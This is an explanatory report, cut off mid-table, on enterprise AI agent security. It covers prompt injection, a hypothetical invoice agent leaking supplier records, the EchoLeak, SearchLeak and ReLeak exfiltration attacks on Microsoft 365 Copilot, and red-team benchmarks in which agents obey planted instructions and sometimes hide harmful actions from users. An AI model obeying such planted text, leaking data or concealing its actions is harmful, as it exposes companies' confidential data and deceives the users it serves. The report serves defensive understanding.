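# Security risks of AI agents in enterprise systems, and why they draw security, IT and data teams together

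## How AI agents get access to company systems, and who grants it

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools, with little or no human approval of each step. A tool is a function that the agent can call, such as reading a mailbox, querying a database or running code. Companies use agents to manage calendars, process invoices, sort security alerts and release software. For these jobs, agents need access to systems that, until recently, only employees and fixed programs could reach. Usually several people grant this access, in departments with different duties. When a security incident involves an agent, the company therefore needs to establish both what the agent could reach and who knew about that access.

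### The agent loop

Unlike a plain chatbot, which takes a question and returns text, an agent repeats a cycle of querying a model and running the tools it requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent first assembles a text prompt containing the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the agent's own code executes it, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle ends when the model returns a final answer. One user request can trigger hundreds of tool calls.

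The model only produces text. The surrounding program turns that text into actions, using whatever access to company systems the program has. The program then adds each tool's output to the text the model uses to produce its next step.

Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, write the same loop as equations. At step *t* the agent's memory is

M_t = μ(M_{t−1}, O_t, Z_{t−1}, E_{t−1}),

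where O_t is the new observation, Z_{t−1} the previous plan and E_{t−1} the feedback from the last action. The model draws a new plan Z_t from a probability distribution that depends on M_t and O_t, and then an action A_t from one that depends on Z_t and M_t. Nothing in these formulas marks who wrote the observation. A stranger's email enters the same memory as the user's request, and the next action depends on that memory.

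### Connectors, access tokens and identities

A connector joins an agent to a company system. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard in which a small server sits in front of a system, such as a customer database, and offers the agent a list of tools. The first version of MCP had no authentication, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online login. MCP's developers later settled on OAuth, a standard that lets software into a system with an access token instead of a password. The token is a digital key that can limit what its holder may do.

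Microsoft's documentation for Foundry, its service for building agents, describes how access is checked when an agent calls a tool. The service first proves to the company's directory of accounts that it may act for this class of agents. The directory then issues a token that names the specific agent, and the service exchanges it for a second token that is valid only for a single target, such as file storage. The target system checks the second token, looks up the roles that an administrator has assigned to the agent, and allows or refuses the call. These steps run automatically, but a person decided what access to grant when assigning the role, perhaps months earlier.

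MCP's rules govern only the link between the agent and the MCP server. South points out that the server must then log in to the system behind it, often using a custom method. Restrictions on the agent also don't always extend to its connectors. Codex restricts its built-in command tool, but Bolin notes that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. A July 2026 revision of MCP tightened the rules for the link between agent and server. According to Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, agents must now check which authority issued an authorization response when the response names one, and may not reuse one authority's credentials with another. The revision also clarifies how an agent can renew its access during tasks that continue long after the user has left. These changes are sensible, but even a flawless token check establishes only that the agent may use the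 tool, not whose wishes it is carrying out.

An agent's access depends largely on its agent identity, meaning the account and credentials it uses. In the simplest arrangement, the agent acts under a user's identity and can reach whatever that user can. South observes that the logs often don't distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. Delegation is a better arrangement, in which the token names both the user and the agent. In Microsoft's version, the agent can reach only resources that the user is allowed to use and has consented to share with it.

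The alternative is to give the agent its own account. The agent can then work when no user is present, and the logs record its actions under its own name. This also allows a different kind of overreach, because the agent may have access that its user lacks. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes a company assistant that runs under enterprise-wide credentials, so an employee who isn't allowed to open a code repository can ask the assistant to fetch its contents. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, therefore recommends keeping the agent's own rights separate from the rights it exercises for a user, and checking both at every step.

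Who grants access also differs between these arrangements. An agent with its own identity needs an administrator to consent to its permissions, according to Microsoft's instructions for autonomous agents. When an agent acts for a user, the user can often consent alone by clicking through a request. South expects people to face thousands of such requests as agents multiply, and to approve them by reflex. Agents are also created more casually than earlier business software was. Microsoft says application accounts are expected to have known owners and long lives, whereas employees may create agents themselves in a tool such as Copilot Studio.

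The traditional safeguard is least privilege, the rule that a person or program gets only the access its task needs. A developer can list in advance the calls a fixed program needs, but an agent works out its calls as it goes, so nobody can list them all beforehand. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict at deployment what actions it will need to take. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses. Companies tend to grant agents more access than they need, and the Coalition for Secure AI lists broad, standing rights given "just in case" among the common failures.

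### Why a model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

Excess access is more dangerous because an agent may follow instructions from people other than its user. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database executes them.

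In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the analogy between the two attacks is misleading, most importantly because a language model does not separate instructions from data. A developer can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never executes the input. A language model receives both as one sequence of tokens, which are fragments of text, and repeatedly predicts the next one. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV that contains hidden text asking for approval, the model receives the scoring instruction and the hidden text in the same form.

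Developers label the parts of a prompt. Codex marks each item with a role, and text from the developer is supposed to carry more weight than text from the user. Developers also train models to respect such rankings, mark outside content as data and add filters that look for suspicious phrases. These measures lower the odds of a successful attack, by amounts that vary widely between models and tests, but none of them creates a boundary that the software enforces. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully close this gap. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, says that the 95 per cent detection rate some products advertise is a failing grade in web security. An attacker can keep rewording a message until one version works.

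David C suggests treating this as a confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program into using its legitimate authority to do what they lack the authority to do themselves. He argues that ordinary confused deputies can be fixed, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so he recommends limiting the damage that confusion can do. He favours a rule from an online exchange between Willison and the developer Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. For example, an agent reading a stranger's email would have no more privileges than the stranger.

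Willison's 2025 article also describes when the danger becomes acute. An agent is open to data theft when it combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control
- a way to send data out.

The third condition is easier to meet than it sounds, since loading an image from a web address or showing the user a link can send data to an outsider. Email almost always meets the second, because anyone can write to a company. Willison also faults MCP for encouraging users to combine tools from different sources, which brings the conditions together unintentionally. Sometimes a single connector meets all three. The connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, could read public issues that anyone can file, open private code, and publish proposed changes that would expose that code.

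Willison's three conditions are a very good account of how attackers can use an agent to steal a company's data, and removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft. But an agent can do serious harm without meeting all three. If it can read a stranger's text and change a payment record, an attacker can use it to tamper with payments without needing a way to send data out.

### Who issues accounts, classifies data and watches for misuse

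In most large companies, different executives are responsible for these conditions. The chief information officer (CIO) runs the IT systems, and the CIO's staff usually issue accounts and install connectors. The *CIO Executive Brief* (2025) from Okta, which sells login software, treats creating and removing employee accounts as part of the CIO's job. The chief data officer (CDO) is responsible for the company's data, including its quality and the rules for its use. This typically includes deciding which records are confidential and who may use them for what. The chief information security officer (CISO) leads the security team, which sets protective controls and watches for misuse. Sharon Chand, who leads Deloitte's US cyber defence practice, divides the responsibilities similarly in an interview with Suer in *AI Risk Management*, but also makes the CIO responsible for fitting AI rules into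 the wider IT strategy.

In practice, only 49 per cent of the organisations in a Deloitte survey had a CISO in 2026, up from 31 per cent in 2023, so somebody else does the work in about half of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISO Role Reaches “Inflexion Point” With Executive-Level Titles* cites research by the firm IANS in which 64 per cent of CISOs report into IT, typically to the CIO or the chief technology officer. That could help, since security and IT share a superior, but it could also mean that the person who judges a connector's risk answers to the person who promised to deliver it. Responsibility for identity can also be divided. An industry interviewee in TechNadu's *Between Compliance, Access, and Accountability* describes human resources, IT, security and software operations all handling it, with nobody responsible for the whole process.

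Data teams tend to be the least involved in granting agents access. Suer describes a historical wall between data professionals and security teams, and guidance on agents partly maintains that separation. The Coalition for Secure AI says its framework is meant to serve an administrator who registers agents, a security engineer who enforces policy at every call, and a compliance officer who traces requests, but it doesn't mention a data officer. Yet Booth and colleagues raise a question that is clearly a data officer's responsibility when they ask how to determine the sensitivity of data once an agent has aggregated it, and whether the user may see the combined result. Companies usually classify records one source at a time, while an agent can draw on several sources in a minute.

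Brian Lett of Dresner Advisory Services, whom Suer also interviewed, warns that the three executives will not naturally cooperate smoothly. He wants the chief executive to give them a clear mandate and well-defined "swim lanes". That would settle disputes over who owns a decision, but it would do less to address harm that results from three decisions combined, each made by the right person.

### An invoice agent, one permission at a time

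The Coalition for Secure AI uses the example of an agent that reads invoices, checks them against purchase orders and proposes payments. A hypothetical variant, built from ordinary parts, shows how harm could come about.

A mid-sized manufacturer receives several hundred invoices a month by email. Many lack an order number or give bank details that differ from those on file, and clerks spend their days writing to suppliers about these problems. The finance department asks for an agent to take over this work. The agent must read the shared invoice mailbox, look up suppliers in the finance database and write to suppliers with questions. Each of these three parts of the request goes to the team that normally handles it.

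| Permission | Who approves it | Why it looks harmless | Condition it supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice mailbox | IT, under the CIO | The mailbox holds only what suppliers send, and the agent cannot delete anything | Untrusted content |
| Read supplier records | Data, under the CDO | The agent is internal, has a plain business need and cannot change a record | Private data |
| Send email outside the company | Security, under the CISO | Clerks send the same questions every day, and a filter scans outgoing mail for malware | A way to send data out |

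Each team has been careful. IT has applied least privilege by granting read access only. The data team has checked the purpose against its rules. Security has looked at the outgoing channel and found a low volume of routine messages.

Then a stranger writes to the invoice mailbox. The message looks like a routine payment query, but one paragraph says that, for a year-end audit, the reply should include the current supplier list with contact names and account numbers. The agent calls its mail tool, which adds the message to the prompt. The model cannot reliably distinguish this request from the finance department's instructions, so it requests a database query. The agent has permission to run the query, and the supplier records are added to the prompt too. The model then requests an email sending the records to the stranger, which the agent also has permission to send. The agent sends it and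 moves on to the next invoice. At the end of the run, the finance department receives a message that the agent has processed the day's mail.

The stranger now has the information needed to write convincing false invoices to the company, or to its suppliers in the company's name. The agent acted as a confused deputy, using its authority over the supplier records on behalf of a stranger who had none. Every access token was valid, and every call passed its check. The stranger did not steal a password or exploit a programming error.

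It would also be hard to reconstruct what happened afterwards. The mail system recorded that the agent opened a message, the database recorded a permitted query, and the mail filter recorded one outgoing email without malware. Each entry may be in a log kept by a different team. If the agent had acted under a clerk's identity, all three entries might show the clerk's name.

Several measures would have stopped the theft, but all have drawbacks. An approval step, which requires a named person to agree before an action takes effect, could hold every outgoing message, but clerks would then have to read the mail again. A fixed rule could restrict recipients to addresses already in the supplier records. That would stop this stranger, but not one who had broken into a real supplier's mailbox. Or the database could release only the record of the supplier whose invoice is under review, which comes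 close to the rule David C recommends. A forged sender address would then expose one record instead of the whole list. This last measure seems to offer the best trade-off, but the data team would think of it only if someone had told them that strangers can write to the agent and that it can reply.

Finer rules on individual calls would be of limited help. A guide from the Coalition for Secure AI gives a sample rule for payments, which requires that the amount not exceed 5,000, the supplier be on an approved list, the agent and the user hold the right roles, and a risk score stay below 70. Apart from the risk score, every test concerns only the call under review. The guide also mentions a control that does address the combination of handling sensitive data and contacting outside services. It marks an agent as "tainted" once it has handled sensitive data and bars it from outside services until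 the taint is cleared. Applied strictly, this would also stop the invoice agent from doing its job, since the agent has to look at a supplier's record before writing to the supplier. The company would need a narrower rule, and whoever wrote it would have to know how the data team classifies the records, what the connectors allow and what misuse looks like in outgoing mail.

### A claim about combinations

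The example suggests that agent risk arises from combinations of permissions that no single team sees. Part of this claim, that risk can come from combinations, is already familiar in research on agents. Goel describes unsafe sequences of tool calls in which no single call is unsafe, and *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes harmless-looking actions that add up to severe damage. In a small experiment, Goel gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 five tools. In the scenario meant to test such sequences, the agent behaved unsafely in all ten runs without safeguards. Because Goel built the scenario to expose the weakness, the result shows that such sequences can happen but gives little indication of how often they do.

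The evidence for the other half of the claim, about the company, is thinner. Saviynt's *2026 CISO AI Risk Report* (2026) describes separate choices, such as a business unit installing an assistant, that seem insignificant alone but together produce systems that act for people without the usual controls. According to Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), fewer than half of the CISOs surveyed could confidently say where their agents were or what those agents could access. Both companies sell identity management products, so they have an interest in these findings. Neither result shows that a combination nobody noticed has caused a loss.

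Individual mistakes in granting access could also explain the risks. Goel attributes many of them to tools with too much privilege, and Tabata holds that established access management practice, applied consistently, remains the right foundation for agents. If they are right, a typical incident should trace back to one permission that was too broad or one token that stayed valid too long, and the function that granted it could have caught the mistake alone. Closer cooperation between security, IT and data teams would then not be needed to prevent it. If the risks instead come from combinations of permissions, there should be incidents in which each permission had a defensible reason and the people who could have recognised the danger each had only part of the information.

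## EchoLeak, an email that could make an assistant leak company data

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Outlook, Teams, Word and Microsoft's other office programs. An outsider could obtain confidential company data by sending an employee one email, even if the employee never opened it or clicked on anything. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security firm Aim Security, reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025 and published it on 11 June 2025, after Microsoft had fixed it. The attack resembles the theft from the invoice agent, except that Copilot had no tool for sending email, and the data left by a route that few administrators would have thought of.

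### How the data got out

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation to answer questions from company material. When an employee asks a question, it searches the emails and files that the employee can open and adds the passages it finds to the model's prompt. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack on this system from public material. They did not reproduce it, and Microsoft keeps parts of its defences secret, so some of the details they give are inferred.

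The attacker sends an employee an email that looks like normal business correspondence. It has no attachment or malware for ordinary mail filters to detect. The email sits in the inbox until the employee asks Copilot a work question and Copilot's search happens to retrieve it. The attacker's text then enters the prompt alongside internal documents.

That text contains instructions meant for the assistant, which makes this a prompt injection attack. Microsoft used a classifier, a program that sorts text into safe and suspicious, to catch such emails, but the researchers found wording that it let through. Copilot then followed the instructions to pick out the most sensitive details in its prompt and write them into a web address. A web address can include almost any text after the site's name, and the server that receives the request can log all of it, so whoever runs the server can read the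 stolen data.

Someone still has to request the address. A simpler version of the attack would have required the employee to click a link. Aim's researchers removed the click by having Copilot present the address as the location of an image, because browsers load images automatically. Microsoft's safeguards at this stage were a filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers and a list of approved sites from which the page could load images. The filter missed the link, and the approved list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request. The browser therefore contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker's server. The employee would have seen, at most, something like a broken image. The email also instructed Copilot not to mention the email in its answer.

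Aim's researchers called EchoLeak the first zero-click AI vulnerability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, all of which combined private data, hostile text and a way to send the data out. EchoLeak differed from them because it needed no click and worked on a product that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted by mid-2024.

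### Severity, repair and harm

Microsoft registered the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities and scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave it 7.5, which counts as high. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares the two records, which both describe an attack that can be carried out over the internet, with no account and no action by the victim. Neither score reflects how many files the victim can open, which varies between companies and largely determines the loss.

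Microsoft began repairs in the spring of 2025 and completed the fix in May. Because Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers, customers had nothing to install. They also had no warning during the roughly four months between Aim's report and the fix. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports that the default settings left them open to the attack.

No customer is known to have lost data. Microsoft said in its disclosure that nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Three days after publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" in the flaw's catalogue entry, which GCVE (2025) reproduces, but noted that an attacker could automate the attack. The only known leaks were the researchers' own, which are evidence that such a theft was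 possible in a widely used product.

Microsoft's statement is probably right, since the stolen data would have passed through one of its own services and the company was well placed to look for it. But Microsoft also had an interest in the answer, and its customers would have found it hard to check, because from inside a company the attack would have looked like an employee's browser contacting Teams.

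### Why the assistant broke no access rule

EchoLeak worked within the employee's permissions. Copilot searched with the employee's own rights, so it read only files the employee could open, and it displayed its answer to the same employee, which the rules also allowed. An auditor checking the access records afterwards would have found only permitted reads. According to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, Copilot is built to follow strict permission models, and EchoLeak got around them. The second claim is misleading and could lead a company to the wrong remedy.

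Reddy and Gujral describe the result as privilege escalation, meaning that someone gains rights they did not have before. The term fits the attacker, a stranger with no account who gained an employee's access. But the employee's and Copilot's rights had not changed, so stricter checks on the employee's password or access token would not have stopped the attack.

The missing rule concerned where the text in the prompt came from. Aim's researchers told reporters that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data. File permissions cannot express such a rule, because they specify which people may open which files, not how one passage in a prompt may affect another. Copilot was a confused deputy, and David C's rule of lowering a model's privileges to those of the text's author would have covered the case.

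Reddy and Gujral propose a similar rule, under which Copilot would answer from internal sources by default and draw on outside email only when the user asked for it. They argue that EchoLeak would then have failed by design. That seems right for the basic attack, but some ordinary work needs both kinds of source at once. An employee who wants to know whether a supplier's new delivery date fits the production plan, for example, needs an answer that uses both the supplier's email and the plan. The rule also needs a way to handle outside emails forwarded by a colleague, which come from an internal address but contain text written by a stranger.

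### Why broad file permissions enlarge the loss

If the assistant can read whatever its user can read, the user's permissions set the upper limit on what an attacker can take. Many employees can open far more than their work requires. A project folder may have been open to the whole company since an old reorganisation, and people who change jobs often keep their old access.

Take two employees of the same company who receive the same malicious email. The figures here are invented. The first employee can open 200 files and the second can open 200,000. Suppose that one file in 500 would do serious harm outside the company, such as a salary list, an acquisition plan or a document full of passwords. On average, the first employee can open 0.4 such files and the second can open 400. If harmful files are scattered at random, the chance that a person with access to *n* files can open at least one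 of them is

1 − (1 − 1/500)^n.

This comes to about 33 per cent for the first employee and is as good as certain for the second.

The attacker would not get all 400 files, because a web address holds a limited amount of text and EchoLeak could take only what Copilot had already retrieved for the employee's question. But the email told Copilot to take the most sensitive details available, so one sensitive file in the prompt would be enough. Broad permissions make it more likely that the prompt contains such a file. These permissions were less dangerous before companies had assistants, because an employee with access to 200,000 files would never come across most of them, whereas Copilot can search them all for every question.

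The same arithmetic shows how much tidying up a company would need to do. Even if IT cut the second employee's access from 200,000 files to 2,000, four harmful files would remain on average, and the chance of at least one would still be 98 per cent. Suppose instead that the data team labels confidential files and the assistant may not use labelled files. If the labels catch 95 per cent of the harmful files, 20 remain among the 200,000. With both measures, the average falls to 0.2 harmful files and the chance of at least one falls to about 18 per cent.

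Real files are not scattered at random. Someone in human resources may have 200 files that are nearly all sensitive, and for that person the labels would matter much more than the number of files. Still, the example gives some reason to think that permissions and labels work better together than either does alone. In many companies, separate teams manage the two.

### ReLeak, the same weakness in 2026

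On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Simonovich works for Cato Networks, which bought Aim Security in September 2025. According to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026), the same team found both EchoLeak and the new attacks. All three attacks begin as EchoLeak did, with an unread email that Copilot retrieves when the employee asks an ordinary question, but they differ in how the data leaves.

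*SearchLeak* (2026), published in June by the data security company Varonis, describes another attack that came between the two. It exploited a flaw in Copilot's enterprise search and required one click. The victim followed a genuine microsoft.com link that had the attacker's instructions in its address, and Copilot carried them out as if the victim had typed them. The attacker had more control than with EchoLeak because they could choose what Copilot searched for. Varonis notes that the attacker in effect gains the victim's access to the organisation's data without logging in.

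| Attack | What triggered it | How the data left | Microsoft's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | A question that retrieved the email | An image address, which Teams fetched | May 2025 |
| SearchLeak | One click on a Microsoft link | An image address, which Bing fetched | By 15 June 2026 |
| ReLeak, through code | A question that retrieved the email | A program that Copilot ran, which contacted an outside server | 17 September 2026 |
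| ReLeak, through files | A question that retrieved the email | A link in a document that Copilot saved, which Microsoft's background processing opened | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, through images | A question that retrieved the email | An image address, which Bing fetched | 15 November 2026 |

Microsoft rated the ReLeak flaw that used code as critical, with a score of 8.6. Microsoft scored SearchLeak 6.5 and the NVD scored it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026), although Microsoft called that flaw critical too. Microsoft scored EchoLeak much higher than the NVD did but SearchLeak lower, so a company should be wary of using these scores to decide which Copilot flaws matter most. Cato knows of no case in which anyone used ReLeak against a real company, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak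 zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), and there is no sign that anyone used EchoLeak that way either.

The dates suggest that Microsoft has been blocking individual attack routes without fixing the underlying cause. By mid-June it had dealt with SearchLeak, which sent data out through Bing. Cato reported its three attacks between 29 July and 20 August, and one of them again sent data out through Bing. According to Faisal, Cato says the attacks worked because Copilot could not reliably tell untrusted content from legitimate instructions, and that Microsoft's protections against prompt injection stopped none of them. The researchers conclude that "too little progress has been made". Cato sells protection for AI systems, so it has a commercial reason to be pessimistic, but the record of fixes supports its conclusion.

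Microsoft doesn't deserve all the blame for this. Nobody can reliably remove the cause, so it is reasonable to block the routes by which data can leave. But the number of routes grows with the product. In 2025 Copilot mostly searched and answered questions. It has since become more of an agent, able to save documents and run code, and the ReLeak researchers used both abilities to get data out. Microsoft had designed the environment where Copilot runs code to have no network connection, but the researchers still extracted data from it.

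### Which controls each function held

Microsoft owned most of the controls that failed in EchoLeak: the classifier, the link filter and the list of approved sites. No customer's CISO, CIO or CDO could have repaired them. In its May 2026 advisory on a different Copilot flaw, *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, Microsoft again told customers that they did not need to do anything. That was true of the repair, but customers had their own controls, which affected how much an attacker could take and whether anyone would notice.

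The data team usually decides on file permissions and data labels, and IT applies those decisions in the file system. Either team could have reduced the possible loss before anyone had heard of EchoLeak by withdrawing access that people no longer needed. This is routine work that requires no knowledge of prompt injection.

IT also controls the assistant's settings, such as who may use it and which sources it may draw on. Reddy and Gujral mention that Microsoft's patches reportedly added options to keep outside communications out of Copilot's answers in some contexts. An administrator can switch on such an option without help, but whether it is worth the inconvenience depends on what the affected employees can open, which the data team is more likely to know. Outbound links are harder for a customer to control, because Microsoft writes Copilot's list of approved sites. When a company builds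 its own agent, its IT and security teams write the list, and they could easily repeat Microsoft's mistake by approving a familiar domain without checking what its services can be made to fetch. Varonis advises companies to review their lists for any service that will fetch an address a user supplies.

The security team is responsible for detecting these attacks, but they gave it few signs to look for. The EchoLeak email contained no malware, the SearchLeak link led to a real Microsoft site, and the outgoing requests went first to Microsoft's own services. Some attacks may leave no trace on the company's side. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to a Gmail account. The request that carried the data came from the provider's servers, so neither the user's browser nor the company's monitoring of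 its own computers might have recorded it. The researchers who found ShadowLeak reported that the attack worked every time in repeated tests.

Reddy and Gujral recommend logging the assistant's prompts, the sources it used and the outside addresses it contacted. A security analyst could then see from the log that an answer had drawn on both a stranger's email and an internal spreadsheet. But in a company that deals with suppliers, the assistant would produce many such answers a day. To pick out the one worth investigating, the analyst would need to know that the spreadsheet was confidential, and the log would show this only if the data team had labelled the spreadsheet.

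## Tests of whether agents obey planted instructions

Microsoft's classifier failed to catch the EchoLeak email, so an obvious remedy is a better classifier or a model that ignores planted instructions. Either would suit a security team, which could adopt it without asking the data team to label files or IT to withdraw access. Since 2024, researchers and AI companies have measured how often agents obey planted instructions, and their results show roughly how much either remedy can help.

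### Competitions to deceive agents

An early standard test was AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. Agents had to complete 97 tasks, such as handling email or making bank transfers, while their tools returned data containing hostile instructions. The attacks succeeded in fewer than 25 per cent of cases against the best agents of the time, and a separate program for detecting attacks cut this to 8 per cent. But the models failed more than a third of the tasks even when nobody was attacking them, so some attacks may have failed only because the agent could not carry them out.

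A fixed set of attacks is also a poor test of how agents handle people who reword failed attempts. The security company Gray Swan therefore ran a public red-teaming competition in March and April 2025, in which people tried to break AI agents to expose their weaknesses. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Nearly 2,000 participants attacked agents built on 22 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, in 44 simulated workplaces and services. They received immediate feedback and competed for $171,800 in prizes. Of about 1.8 million attempts, more than 62,000, or roughly 3.4 per cent, made an agent break its rules. Every model failed at least once on each kind of misbehaviour the organisers tested.

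Some participants typed their attacks to the agent directly, while others planted instructions in content that the agent would read. Planted instructions succeeded in 27.1 per cent of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7 per cent. Where the goal was a forbidden action, the rates were 36.8 and 4.2 per cent. The two methods weren't always used on the same scenarios, which may explain part of the gap. The result is still worrying for companies, because agents that do office work spend much of their time reading text written by other people.

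Zou and colleagues then replayed 4,700 of the best attacks against 19 models. One attempt per goal succeeded for 20 to 60 per cent of goals, depending on the model, and ten attempts succeeded for nearly all goals on most models. More capable models were at most slightly more resistant. GPT-4.5, for example, was far larger than GPT-4o but not proportionally more resistant. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models also tended to work on the others, so an attacker can often develop an attack on one company's model and use it on another's.

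Gray Swan later ran a competition on planted instructions in which an attack counted only if the agent did the harmful thing and hid it from the user. In three weeks, 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts, about 3.2 per cent, succeeded. That is close to the 2025 rate, even though concealment made the task harder. Both rates come from motivated people with unlimited retries, so they don't indicate how often a company's agents will meet a successful attack. But because the successful attacks were hidden from users, a company probably shouldn't count on its employees to notice one.

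### What the 2026 system cards report

AI developers publish a system card with each major model to report its safety test results. The card that Anthropic published for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 includes results from a prompt injection benchmark that Gray Swan built from its competitions, with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. A single attempt succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1 per cent of cases, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded in 1.0 per cent. The most resistant model from another company was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2 per cent within 15 attempts. Most other companies' models were between 24 and 53 per cent.

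OpenAI's results are weaker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own tests found a low failure rate for attacks through the chat and a higher one for attacks through tools and outside content. On an earlier version of Gray Swan's benchmark, the most capable GPT-5.6 model, Sol, failed against 3.1 per cent of single attempts and 20.0 per cent of attackers given 15 attempts. The security writer Bruce Schneier reproduces these figures in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The 15-attempt rate for the previous model, GPT-5.5, was almost the same, at 20.8 per cent.

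Gray Swan ran the tests and the gap is too wide to dismiss, although Anthropic has an interest in publishing comparisons it wins. A bigger reservation is that the percentages depend heavily on which attacks the benchmark contains. In July, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0 per cent of cases. In September, when the published results covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, the figure was 4.8 per cent.

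Anthropic also reports tests with an attacker that adapts. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker called Shade on earlier Claude models, using the same scenarios as the test, and gave it 200 attempts at each scenario. A separate test of web browsing used attacks that had worked against an older model, with ten attempts each. Anthropic ran every test with and without its filters, which inspect what the tools return before the model acts on it. In the browsing test, a second filter also blocked actions that looked dangerous.

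| Test of Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts, no filter | Successful attempts, filter on | Scenarios breached, no filter | Scenarios breached, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer screen | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 2.64% | 0% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

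The second row is the most informative about filters. The filter stopped more than three quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, yet the attacker still got through at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. A thief needs to steal a supplier list only once, so for many companies the number of scenarios breached matters more than the share of attempts stopped. Anthropic considers this attacker much stronger than a real one, because a real attacker usually can't practise on the company's own agent and risks discovery with each failure. That is a fair point, though an insider or a former contractor might know the agent well.

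The browsing result of no breaches in 110 scenarios is excellent, but the true breach rate could still be above zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, a true rate of 2.7 per cent would produce no breaches about one time in twenty (0.973^110 ≈ 0.05).

Fable 5.1 has a safeguard against misuse for hacking, which hands suspicious requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the coding test with the original attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 95 per cent of the requests, and every successful attack went through it. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, or on the 2,826 it answered itself in the test with the stronger attacker. Fable 5.1 may therefore be much more resistant than the table suggests, although the safeguard could also have passed on the most aggressive attacks and left it the easier ones. Customers get whichever model answers,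 so a security team that chose Fable 5.1 for its resistance would have been relying mostly on Opus 4.8 in the test with the original attacker.

### What happens when an attacker tries again

Suppose that one attempt succeeds with probability *p* and that attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next. All *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

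1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker has about a 39 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and about a 92 per cent chance in 500. Sending 500 emails costs almost nothing, so an agent that resists 99.5 per cent of attempts can still be poorly secured.

But attempts on agents are not really independent. The published figures give the rate for one attempt and for 15, which allows a rough check.

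| Model | One attempt | 15 attempts, if independent | 15 attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (earlier benchmark) | 3.1% | 37.6% | 20.0% |

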